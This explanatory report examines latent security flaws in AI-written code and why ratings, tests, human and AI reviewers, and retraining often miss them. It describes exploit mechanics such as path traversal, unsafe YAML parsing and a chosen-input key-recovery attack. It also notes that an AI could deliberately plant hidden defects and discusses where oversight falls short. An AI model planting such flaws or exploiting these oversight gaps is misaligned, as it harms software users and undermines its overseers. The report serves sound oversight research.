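# Overseeing AI outputs whose flaws appear only later under adversarial pressure

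## Why do some flaws stay hidden until someone attacks?

Some flaws in software, contracts and technical designs cause no trouble in ordinary use and do harm only once someone goes looking for them. For example, a program that unpacks ZIP archives writes each file into a folder the user has picked. With an archive of holiday photographs, this works as expected. But whoever builds an archive chooses the file names, and a name can include characters that mean "go up one folder". An unpacker that never checks the names will write a file wherever the archive's maker wants it, perhaps over a program that the computer runs later.

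Programmers keep reproducing this flaw. Android Developers' *Zip Path Traversal*, Google's guidance for app developers, warns that Java's standard ZIP library does not check for such names and that many outside libraries are vulnerable too. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53486* (2026) describes a variant that turned up in July 2026 in decompress, a JavaScript unpacking library. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Another entry for the same library, Red Hat's *CVE 2026 10732*, describes a crafted archive that gets past the protections the library's developers added after a flaw in 2020.

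AI systems now write much of the code that companies ship, and their users mostly judge it by whether it works. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) use a document importer with this same weakness to explain why that is not enough. They grade AI-written programs with two sets of tests. Functional tests check that a program does what the user asked on expected inputs, while security tests replay an attack to see whether it succeeds. The researchers ran both sets on a vulnerable program and its repaired version. They required the vulnerable version to pass the functional tests and fail the security test, and the repaired version to pass both. Because both versions had to pass the functional tests, those tests cannot tell them apart.

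In one of their cases, careful ordinary testing missed a security flaw. The model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports data from archives. It wrote 27 checks, found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives, and ended with 33 checks. Its code then passed all 14 of the researchers' hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the parser it had chosen let text in an uploaded file determine which kinds of objects the program created. Two other models chose a safer parser and passed every test.

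### What counts as a latent defect

A latent defect is a flaw that causes no visible failure in ordinary use and does harm only later, when an adversary finds and exploits it. An adversary is anyone who deliberately searches for the input, reading or situation in which an output fails.

Both features matter. An unpacker that garbles every file name with an accent in it has an ordinary error, which users notice within days and complain about. If an unpacker instead crashes on one archive size in a billion, someone will hit the bug eventually, but if nobody gains from the crash, nobody looks for it, and how often it happens depends only on chance. The bug can become a latent defect without any change to the code if someone works out how to profit from the crash.

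Much of the vocabulary for hidden flaws predates AI-written code. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, calls a fault dormant until some input activates it. It defines a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external one to harm the system. For software, the term more narrowly means a latent defect that an attacker could use to break a security property, such as the secrecy of a password. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to cause harm. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's developers, so no fix exists.

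Having a vulnerability is not the same as being in danger from it. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, separate hazards from risks: badly flawed code on a web server is a hazard, but it poses no real-world risk if attackers have no practical way to get their data to it. Raw counts of vulnerabilities can therefore overstate the danger. (They can also go out of date, since a later change to the server may open the route.)

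Contracts can have the same kind of flaw. A supply contract might fix the price of a metal for five years and put no limit on quantity. While the market price stays near the fixed price, both sides are content. Then the market price triples, the buyer's lawyer rereads the clause, and the buyer orders ten times the usual amount to resell it. The adversary is the other party to the deal, who needs no special skill, only a motive to read closely. Anyone who approved the draft at signing would have seen a clear and workable agreement.

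A design can have a flaw that isn't in any single part. Aitel and Geer give the example of Spectre, a weakness in computer processors that became public in 2018. Chips save time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting on them early. Spectre came from several pieces of hardware and software, each correct on its own, that together let an attacker extract secret information from this guesswork. Similarly, a cryptographic design may encrypt and decrypt every message correctly for years before a mathematician finds an attack on it.

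### Average loss and worst-case loss

Ordinary use and attack differ in who picks the input. Let L(x) be the loss when a program receives input x, and p(x) the probability that ordinary use supplies x. Ordinary users draw inputs at random from p, so their average loss per input is the sum of p(x) × L(x) over all inputs. An attacker chooses the input that causes the worst-case loss, which is the largest value of L(x), however small p(x) is.

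Suppose exactly one input in 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) triggers a flaw in a program that handles a million random inputs a day. On average the flaw first appears after about 4,295 days, or nearly 12 years, and the chance of seeing it in the first year is about 8%. If the flaw causes a million-dollar loss each time it is triggered, the average loss is around two hundredths of a cent per input, and few managers would pay for an investigation over that amount. An attacker who knows the input can cause the full million-dollar loss on the first day.

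Random testing before release does not help much. A million random tests would have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting the bad input. A 95% chance would take nearly 13 billion tests, equal to 35 years of traffic at a million inputs a day. A fast machine might manage that many, but if the trigger were one input in 2^64, the average wait at the same daily rate would be about 50 billion years. Rarity gives little protection against an attacker who understands the program, because they can read the code, work backwards from the faulty step to the input that reaches it, and trigger the flaw in a single attempt.

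In *Practical realisation and elimination of an ECC-related software bug attack*, Brumley, Barbosa and colleagues studied a similar flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A shortcut in the library's arithmetic occasionally gave a wrong product. For random numbers the probability of an error was below roughly one in 54 million, too low for the library's random tests to catch it. An ordinary user who hit the bug would have seen one failed connection, and when someone reported it on the developers' mailing list in 2007, people regarded it as a minor functional issue. The researchers then worked out how to choose numbers that caused the error on purpose. They sent these to a server that reused its key and watched whether each connection succeeded or failed. They learned something about the server's private key from each result, and 633 queries were enough to recover all of it.

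Earlier theoretical work anticipated this result. In *Bug Attacks*, Carmeli (2014) describes joint work with the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir on processors that multiply even one pair of numbers incorrectly. Such a bug is a nuisance for most purposes, but in several encryption schemes it can leak the entire secret key, sometimes after a single well-chosen message.

Carmeli adds that an intelligence agency could plant such a pair of numbers in secret. Latent defects can be accidental, but a person or an AI system could also insert one on purpose and hide it where reviewers rarely look. Most of the available evidence concerns accidental flaws.

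### Why a rating at delivery misses the harm

Developers train many AI models partly on human ratings. A person picks the better of two outputs or scores each one, and training adjusts the model to produce more outputs like those rated highly. Developers often train a second model to predict these ratings, then use its predictions in place of a person's ratings.

The field of scalable oversight develops methods for people to supervise AI work that they cannot fully check unaided. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe the problem as giving accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. One proposal is debate, in which a second AI system looks for faults in the first one's answer and a human judges the exchange. The field has made progress in limited scenarios, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate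 Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

Much of this work starts from the worry that the judge may not be able to follow what the AI has done. Latent defects add another problem, which is that the harm may come only after the judge has scored the output. Suppose two programs for unpacking archives are identical except that one checks the file names inside the archive. A rater who tries both on twenty normal archives gives them the same score, so training doesn't favour the safe one. If the check makes the program a little slower, or makes it refuse an odd but harmless archive, the unsafe version may even score higher. The rater could do better by reading the code or attacking it, but no rater can take account of a break-in that will happen next year. Wu and colleagues suggest that models fail to anticipate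 attacks partly because developers have concentrated on training them to pass tests.

Security tests in the rating process would help, but *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) points out that such tests cannot cover every malicious input. They can therefore prove that code is vulnerable, but not that it is secure.

### When late correction is good enough

Feedback does not have to be perfect at the start if the system can learn from its mistakes before they do much damage. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this idea precise in 2021, calling it the low-stakes setting. A situation is low-stakes if a few decisions can do only a little damage, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. If the system starts to behave badly, its developers collect new data and retrain it before anything serious happens.

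The formal version, which Buhl and colleagues adopt for their own argument, uses three quantities. T is the total number of decisions the system makes, ρ (rho) is a bound on how much any single decision can change the total value of what follows, and k is the latency, the number of decisions made before a model retrained on the results of a given decision can take over. The goal is a total value within O(ρk√T), or at most a constant times ρk√T, of what an aligned system would achieve. An aligned system is one that does what its overseers want.

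This is reassuring because dividing the bound by T gives an average shortfall per decision of at most a constant times ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. If ρ, k and the constant are all 1, the total shortfall is at most 100 after 10,000 decisions (0.01 per decision) and at most 1,000 after a million (0.001 per decision). The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage that can accumulate before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. It also assumes a perfect training objective, one that gives each output its true value. Even then, researchers can prove such bounds only for a mathematically convenient class of learning problems that excludes neural networks, for which the argument is more of an informed hope.

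Latent defects break the condition on k, the number of outputs a model produces before a retrained model replaces it. A company may retrain its model every week, but retraining on last week's outputs doesn't teach the model to avoid a flaw that everyone still believes is good code. The delay that matters runs from when the model writes the flaw to when a model trained on its discovery takes over. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs a day and its developers retrain it weekly. Based on the retraining schedule alone, k is about 7,000. If people take 200 days to discover a certain kind of flaw and retraining takes another week, the effective k for that flaw is about 207,000, roughly thirty times larger, and the model may have repeated the flaw in many of those programs.

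A perfect objective would avoid the delay by penalizing the program at delivery for future harm. Ordinary ratings cannot do that, so the developer can either train immediately on a score that misses the flaw or wait for better evidence while k grows. Whether training can still use the late evidence is a separate problem.

The other factor, ρ, can also be large. One vulnerable library may end up in thousands of products, and an attacker can choose to strike when the damage will be greatest. Buhl and colleagues keep ρ low in their scenario by confining an AI research agent to a datacentre with no outside connection, letting it work for perhaps 12 hours, and then resetting the machines. This is a sensible way to limit what the agent can do while it runs, but it does much less about flaws in the work the agent hands over, because resetting the datacentre does not change a program that somebody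 has already installed elsewhere.

### The race between repair and attack

For work already in use there is a simpler condition than Christiano's. It needs three periods. The detection lag is the time between the release of a flawed output and its overseer's discovery of the flaw. After that comes the time the developers need to write a fix and the users need to install it. The third period runs from release to the first exploitation, meaning the first time an attacker uses the flaw to do harm. Late discovery is good enough to prevent harm if

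detection lag + time to fix and install < time to first exploitation.

The left-hand side is the exposure window, the time during which a released flaw can be exploited. It ends only when the user installs the fix, so its length varies between users. Say the developers find a flaw 90 days after release and publish a fix on day 100. One customer installs it on day 105 and another on day 400. If the first attack comes on day 200, the condition holds only for the first customer. The OpenSSL bug also remained in use after it was fixed. OpenSSL's developers had corrected it in a later version, but Brumley and colleagues found the old version still in releases of Debian and Ubuntu, two major versions of the Linux operating system.

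The inequality resembles an older rule from physical and computer security. Winn Schwartau states it as P > D + R, meaning that a barrier must hold for longer than it takes to detect an attack and react to it. In his example of a jewellery shop, detection and reaction take 121 seconds, so a window that holds for three minutes would give the police time to arrive, unlike one that breaks at once. Schwartau measures time from the start of the attack, but for a latent defect it is measured from release, when there may be no attacker. This gives the defenders a head start, but it helps only if someone is looking for the defect.

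Of the three periods, an AI developer could most easily begin to record the detection lag. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies do this for samples of the research work their models produce, recording what sort of review each output had, what defects were found and how long each took to find. Such records would tend to understate the lag, because a flaw nobody has found yet has no discovery time to record. The time to first exploitation is harder to know, because attackers do not announce when they start. With a zero-day, the overseer may first learn of the flaw from the attack, and by then the condition has already failed.

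## How often does AI-written code contain such flaws?

The rate depends heavily on which code is counted. When researchers set tasks that each carry the risk of a known security mistake, current AI coding agents (models that can read files, write code and run it without help) make that mistake in about three quarters of the programs that otherwise work. Nobody has a reliable rate for ordinary code. Automatic scanners raise new security warnings on roughly 2% of the changes that AI tools make to public projects, but some of those warnings are false alarms, and scanners miss some flaws.

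### Rewriting code that once had a flaw

The three-quarters figure comes from the Last Secure Code Benchmark, the source of the document importer in the previous section. Wu and colleagues collected 150 vulnerabilities from real projects, 115 from public CVE entries and 35 that security experts adapted from their own companies' Java code. For each one, they deleted the code around the flaw and had an AI agent write it again. They did this with three amounts of code: a few functions (155 lines on average), the whole files that had contained the flaw (1,782 lines), and as much of the project as an agent could reasonably rebuild (4,120 lines), for a total of 450 tasks in seven programming languages.

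The instructions don't mention security. The researchers wanted to imitate vibe coding, in which a user describes what the software should do and accepts the result while reading little or none of the code. Neutral instructions are hard to write because describing the flawed code can end up requiring the flaw, while describing the repaired code can reveal the fix. One AI agent therefore drafted the instructions without seeing the fix. A second agent, which had the fix, checked that every clause was true of both versions, and five security experts reviewed the result.

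The agents never see the tests used to grade them. Many of the tests that came with the CVE cases only searched a program's text for certain words, so an agent could have passed by putting those words in a comment. The experts rewrote these tests to attack the running program. The researchers also pasted the fix into each vulnerable program as comments, which does not change how it runs, and kept a task only if that program still failed the tests.

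Six agents attempted each task once. The last column of the table comes from a second run, in which four of them also received a one-sentence reminder about security.

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | not run |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
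| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | not run |

Kimi-K3 produced the most working programs and the fewest secure ones. In the first run, 1,773 of the six models' 2,347 working programs (76%) failed the security tests. No model wrote a secure version for 252 of the 450 tasks, which matters for any plan to have one model audit another's code.

Avoiding a vulnerability once is weak evidence that a model will avoid it again. Even the most consistent model, Claude Fable 5, avoided the same vulnerability at all three task sizes in only 18 of the 150 cases. Security did not decline as tasks got larger. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote working, secure code in 20% of the smallest tasks and 31% of the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding code and so rebuilds the original flaw, while an agent designing a whole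 module has to choose its own checks.

The experts also read 20 failed attempts by each model. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 had often reproduced the public project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. The benchmark therefore partly tests what the models have memorized, and they might do better on software that has no famous flawed original. Claude Fable 5 also lost some attempts because Anthropic's content-safety system rejected them. It produced 113 secure programs and GPT-5.6-Sol produced 111, a difference too small to rank the two.

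### One open choice in an import service

Kimi-K3's import service, mentioned in the previous section, passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. The details show that a small choice can cause such failures.

The service is part of a platform that stores settings for other programs. It exports the settings as a ZIP archive of files in YAML, a common text format for settings, and reads such archives back in. The 208-line specification requires the service to parse each file as YAML but doesn't say how. YAML files can contain tags that name a type of Java object. By default, the Java library SnakeYAML creates an object of whatever type a tag names, even if the file came from an untrusted source.

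Kimi-K3 used the default, and none of its own checks included a malicious archive. The hidden security tests uploaded four such archives. Three made the service create a file on the server, and the fourth made it contact a machine the testers controlled.

The two models that passed, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, used the same library with a stricter option that rejects such tags. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same choice as Kimi-K3 and failed the same four tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's program did not compile. So three of the five programs that compiled were vulnerable.

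### Local checks and unstated policies

How often the agents avoided a flaw depended greatly on its type. They did best on memory safety flaws, which let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for some data. Pooled over the six models, 34% of these attempts were both working and secure. One task came from libheif, a library for reading images, where some images point to others through a list of references. The original code read past the end of this list if a malicious file left it empty. Five of the six models checked for an empty list. Qwen3.8-Max did so without mentioning the danger in its working notes, and it seems to have included the check simply because careful programmers write such loops that way.

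Flaws in handling file paths came next, along with injection flaws, in which a program treats an outsider's text as instructions. Agents avoided each kind in 24% of attempts. Within the injection group, they avoided injected operating-system commands in about 35% of attempts, often by passing a command's arguments as a list, which leaves no command line for an attacker to extend, but they avoided injected program code in only 5%. They avoided flaws in access control, the rules for who may do what, in 18%.

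The models almost always failed on two types of flaw. In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch something the attacker cannot reach directly. Three of the models' 126 attempts produced code that worked and was secure. In information exposure, a program reveals data it should keep private, and one of 144 attempts produced working, secure code.

A task from LocalAI, a program for running AI models, shows why the first of these is hard. The agents had to write a function that fetches the content at an address, which could point to a file on the server's disk. All six wrote code that would read any file there, including the system's list of user accounts. A single check that the file is inside the models folder fixes the flaw.

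The information-exposure example is even simpler. Syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software, prints its own settings, including a password, in reports that users publish. The agents had to write the nine lines that define the settings. The neighbouring settings were all printable, and all six models made the password printable too. Claude Fable 5 ran the finished program and, as a sign that it worked, reported that this group of settings appeared in the output.

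A programmer can tell from the code alone whether a list might be empty. Judging whether a setting is secret, or which files a server may hand out, requires knowing where the program will run and who will see its output, and often nobody has written that down. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents make code secure as a side effect of writing it well, not by anticipating attacks. If so, better general programming skill should help more with memory errors than with missing policies.

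### Reminders and extra work

To test whether the agents fail only because nobody asked for security, the researchers reran four models with an added sentence asking for code that is "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of secure code nearly doubled, from 24.7% to 46.2%. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained about 16 points each, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. The share of working programs hardly changed, so the reminder is worth including.

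A general request for security still left most tasks insecure, and information exposure and request forgery remained among the categories with the worst results. Such a request does not tell an agent which data is confidential.

Letting an agent work longer doesn't reliably make its code secure either. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns per task (a turn is one step, such as reading a file or running a test) and secured the most tasks. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many turns and secured fewer tasks. Because these models also differ in ability, a better test is to compare the same model's solutions to tasks of the same size. In those comparisons, secure programs mostly took about as many turns as vulnerable ones, except that Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 took markedly more turns on their secure solutions to the largest tasks.

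An earlier benchmark, SusVibes, had found much the same with older models. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) tested agents on 186 tasks from Python projects, each asking for a feature that a human programmer had once written insecurely. The setup that produced the most working code, Claude 4 Sonnet running in the SWE-agent framework, solved 57% of the tasks but only 11.8% securely, so 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

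Those agents already had a general reminder to consider security, and more specific help made little difference. When the researchers told the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid, its share of secure solutions rose to 15.1%. When they asked it to first pick the likely weaknesses from a list, that share rose to 14.5%, but the share of working solutions dropped from 57% to 50%. The agent picked about seven types per task and often still missed the relevant one.

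The two benchmarks use different tasks, so they are only loosely comparable. Still, the best models solved 57% of tasks in the first and about 90% in the second, while the vulnerable share of the leading models' working code fell only from 79% to 72%. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, reported in October that progress was slow and that Claude and GPT-6 led the rankings.

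### What the benchmarks leave out

None of these percentages is the chance that a random AI-written program is vulnerable. Wu and colleagues ranked their CVE cases by the size of the repair and of the project, took the hardest first, and then favoured the most severe types of weakness. More importantly, every test task gives the agent a chance to introduce a vulnerability, which many everyday programming tasks do not. Suppose one everyday task in twenty gives it that chance, and the agent gets three quarters of those wrong. Just under 4% of its programs would then have a vulnerability of this kind, but an agent writing 1,000 programs a day would still produce nearly 40 vulnerable ones.

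The benchmarks also cannot show that AI writes less secure code than people do. Both include only cases that the original developers got wrong, so those developers would score zero. A fair comparison would give the same instructions to programmers who had never seen the project, which neither team did.

The results are also biased in the other direction, because the security tests check only for the vulnerability that the original project had. A program counted as secure may still contain other flaws that nobody tested for.

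### Warnings in code already in use

Studies of real projects avoid the selection problem, but it is hard to tell in them which code is AI-written and which flaws are real. The largest, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), followed about 302,600 commits, or saved sets of changes, in 6,299 fairly popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each commit carried an explicit trace of one of five AI coding assistants, such as a bot's account name or a line naming the assistant as co-author.

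The researchers ran static analysers on the code before and after each commit. A static analyser checks a program without running it and flags patterns that often indicate problems. If a warning appeared only after the commit, on a line the commit had changed, the researchers counted it as an issue the AI had introduced. They then looked for the same issue in the project's latest version.

They found 484,366 issues. Nearly nine in ten were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without breaking it. Another 22,687 were security issues, which came from 5,142 commits, or 1.7% of all commits. AI-written commits introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed, but they fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced.

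Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version. The share was similar for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) and under three months old (21.3%), which suggests that an issue nobody removes early tends to stay. These figures cover issues of every kind, so the rate for vulnerabilities alone may differ. They also count an issue as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the file for an unrelated reason.

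A security warning is also not a confirmed vulnerability. The most common warning, with 8,677 cases, concerned code that builds a file path by joining pieces. This is dangerous if an outsider can choose one of the pieces, such as a file name inside an archive, and harmless if the program supplies them all. In another case, GitHub Copilot wrote code that passed a fixed command to the operating system in a risky way. Liu and colleagues point out that this was not necessarily exploitable but could have become so if a later change had added user input to the command.

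Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 99 issues by hand and judged 86% of them real. Only 4.7% of all issues were security issues, so the sample would contain about five, too few to show how reliable the security warnings are. They may be much less reliable than the rest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 alerts from a security analyser while building *RealSec-bench*, a benchmark of Java code, and found that only 45% were genuine. The GitHub study used a different analyser and covered other languages, but if the same rate held there, about 10,000 of its 22,687 security warnings would be real.

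Scanners can also miss flaws, because they search for risky patterns and a missing policy may leave no pattern to find. Syft's password setting looked just like the harmless settings next to it. The weaknesses that agents handle worst may therefore be among those that a scan of public code is most likely to miss.

Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-written commits with human ones. They argue that no clean human sample exists, because developers often use AI without leaving a trace. Without that comparison, the ratio of 1.5 shows that AI-written commits added more security warnings than they removed, but not whether human commits would have done better.

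### Guessing who wrote the code

Another approach is to guess authorship from the code itself. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combined several existing detectors of AI-written text and applied them to the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects and to more than 7,000 code changes connected with CVEs. By this measure, people had introduced over three quarters of the vulnerabilities. The flaws attributed to AI were about as severe as the human ones, with median scores of 7.0 and 7.1 on the standard ten-point scale, but were somewhat more often open to attack over a network (87% against 81%).

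The detector is too inaccurate to support much of this. On a test set that was half human-written and half AI-written, it was right 72% of the time, and its error rates imply that it labels about 29% of human-written files as AI. The researchers report that the share of AI-written files ranges from 25% for Java to 45% for TypeScript, but a detector with that error rate would give a figure in the same range for code that contained no AI work. Misclassification also mixes the two groups, which would make AI and human flaws look alike even if they differed.

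*AI Code in the Wild* also claims that AI-introduced defects last longer when human review is shallow. This is plausible, since a quick review is less likely to catch a flaw that causes no visible failure. But the study reports no measurements of how thorough the reviews were or how long the defects survived, so the claim is still a hypothesis.

### Counting confirmed cases

The Vibe Security Radar, a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, checks whether AI tools helped write the code behind confirmed vulnerabilities. According to a commentary by AppSec Labs, the project traces each flaw in the public databases to the commit that introduced it. It then searches that commit for more than 15 signatures of AI tools, such as bot email addresses and co-author lines. Each case is therefore a known vulnerability in released software, which is much stronger evidence of a flaw than a scanner's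 warning.

By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had linked 78 CVEs and similar advisories to AI-written code, 43 of them of high or critical severity. It had scanned 46,831 advisories, with coverage starting in May 2025. New cases rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

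78 is less than 0.2% of 46,831, but this is not the AI share of new vulnerabilities, because only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, which the method needs to identify the faulty lines. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, described another limitation in an email quoted in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. OpenClaw, which appears to be largely vibe-coded, had more than 300 security advisories, but Zhao's team could confidently link only about 20 of them to AI because most traces of AI had disappeared from the project's history. From projects like this, Zhao estimated that the true total was five to ten times the 74 cases confirmed at that point, or roughly 370 to 740.

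That estimate is rough because it relies on a few projects where the team suspects heavy AI use. The monthly rise could mean that AI tools were writing worse code, but it could equally reflect more AI-written code, more tools that sign their work, or more people looking for flaws in a few popular projects. Five of the ten most recent entries on the dashboard in March were for OpenClaw.

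## Can a reviewer find the flaw before release?

Review before release catches many hidden flaws, but not enough for an approval to show that code is safe. In tests from November 2026, the best AI reviewers found or repaired between half and two thirds of the vulnerabilities. People cannot easily catch the rest, because AI tools now produce code faster than anyone can read it.

### Human reviewers

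The first person to review AI-written code is usually the programmer who asked for it. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment on how well these programmers judge the code's security. The researchers gave 47 people, most of them students, five small programming tasks with security pitfalls. A randomly chosen group of 33 could use an AI assistant built on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, while the other 14 worked without one.

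People with the assistant wrote secure code less often on four of the five tasks. One task, similar to the ZIP unpacker, was to write a function that opens a file but refuses any path outside a folder named /safedir. 12% of the group with the assistant solved it securely, compared with 29% of the others. The assistant's code often checked only that the path began with "/safedir", but such a path can still leave the folder by using "..", which means "go up one folder".

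Yet on every task, people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. One of them wrote tests to check that the assistant's message-signing code worked, saw it pass, and submitted it with the security flaw still in it. Among people with the assistant, 87% of the secure answers involved significant edits to its output.

The experiment is small and old. The 29% is four people, and across all tasks the difference between the groups was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). In another early experiment, by Sandoval and colleagues, people who wrote C code with an assistant produced only 10% more security bugs, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites newer randomized experiments, from 2026, in which Shen and Tamkin had developers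 learn an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI made them worse at understanding the library's concepts, reading code and debugging, which are the skills a reviewer needs.

In most companies, a colleague also reads each change before it joins the shared code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happened to this step at a software company whose technology chief asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer among the 802 they followed was producing 44 pull requests (proposed code changes) a month, up from 21.

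Pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that received automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%.

None of this showed up in the company's quality figures. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (a revert) even fell slightly. But developers revert a change when they notice a problem, so the revert rate doesn't include latent defects. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 20 because they broke something. If the number of hidden vulnerabilities in those changes rises from ten to 100 and nobody finds them, the revert rate stays at 2%. He et al. acknowledge that reverts miss defects and incidents, and treat the flat revert rate only as evidence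 against a sudden drop in quality.

### AI reviewers

If people cannot read everything, AI systems might review it for them or point them to the lines that need checking. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early reviewer of this kind, built at OpenAI to help the people who rate a model's answers during training.

Training an AI critic takes code with known bugs, so the researchers who built CriticGPT paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

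CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did, although they had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. In the paper's /safedir example, ChatGPT's answer checked how the path began, and CriticGPT warned that a folder with a similar name (such as /safedir_old) would pass. The researchers also ran CriticGPT on training answers that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

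CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but included more imaginary ones. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms. False alarms remain a concern with newer reviewers. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate instructions can make a model more likely to criticize correct code. A team that receives too many false alarms may stop reading them.

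CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code in which people had planted bugs. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) used real vulnerabilities that had reached Airbnb's software and that outside researchers, hired testers or staff later reported. For 40 of these, they showed an AI agent the pull request that had introduced the flaw. In a second test of 49 flaws, they gave the agent the whole codebase as it stood just before the fix. Another AI system judged whether the agent's findings would have dealt with the known flaw.

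GPT-5.5 did best on the pull requests, finding 57% of the flaws, and Sonnet 4.6 did best on whole codebases, finding 69%. The samples are small, so the true rates could plausibly be from 42% to 72% for pull requests and from 56% to 81% for codebases. The 57% may also be too high, because the researchers had first improved the agent's instructions by studying its failures. Still, an agent like this might have caught about half of these flaws before release. It might do worse on flaws that remain undiscovered, since the sample contains only flaws that somebody eventually found.

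### Finding a flaw and repairing it

An overseer who knows about a flaw can hold back the release, but someone still has to fix the flaw. Two benchmarks from late 2026 grade AI agents on both finding and fixing flaws.

In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted new vulnerabilities in real open-source projects. Their 250 tasks cover 185 types of weakness. In each task, an agent receives the code and a description of the threats the system faces, but no hint of what the flaw is, where it is or how many places it affects. The agent has an hour to find and repair the flaw. The repair counts only if it blocks the researchers' attacks and leaves the program's normal functions working.

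Claude Opus 5.5 came first, succeeding in 67.1% of single attempts. It solved 79.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but a company could not count on that figure because the company would not have the hidden attacks that show which attempt worked. Results were weakest for logins and user sessions, and for the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of a system, with no agent reaching 60% in either category. Flaws in these categories often depend on who should be allowed to do what, which agents also handle badly when they write code.

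Scores were much lower on the other benchmark. In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, each with two sets of agent software, on 353 tasks. The best combination used GLM-5.3 and fully repaired 28.3% of the programs. Most of the models were older than those tested on CWE-bench, but that cannot fully explain the lower scores, because GLM-5.3 scored 42% on CWE-bench.

SecProbe is stricter about completeness. Each program contains several flaws, usually in different files, and an agent fails the task if it leaves any in place. An agent with a 70% chance of fixing each flaw would fully repair a program with four independent flaws only 24% of the time. Partial repairs were common. The vulnerable programs started with an average grade of 44.5 out of 100, and Kimi K3 raised this to about 76. But an attacker needs only one remaining flaw, so the strict score is a better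 guide to whether a program is safe to release.

Neither benchmark's headline score distinguishes an agent that overlooked a flaw from one that found it and repaired it badly. The difference matters a lot to an overseer, because a bad repair is at least a warning that something was wrong. A repair that passes the tests can also be incomplete. Experts examined 100 such repairs from SecProbe and judged that eight had not fully fixed the problem.

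### When reviewers miss the same flaws

A second reviewer helps only by catching flaws the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both will miss 4% (20% × 20%), so 40 flaws in every 1,000 get through. If they miss exactly the same flaws, 200 get through, as many as with one reviewer. When two checkers, or a writer and a checker, tend to miss the same flaws, researchers call this correlated errors.

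Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for the case of a writer and a checker. Let b(x) be the chance that the writer puts a flaw into task x, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it. If chance alone decides the outcome within each task, the share of tasks that end with an undetected flaw is

average of b × average of t + Cov(b, t).

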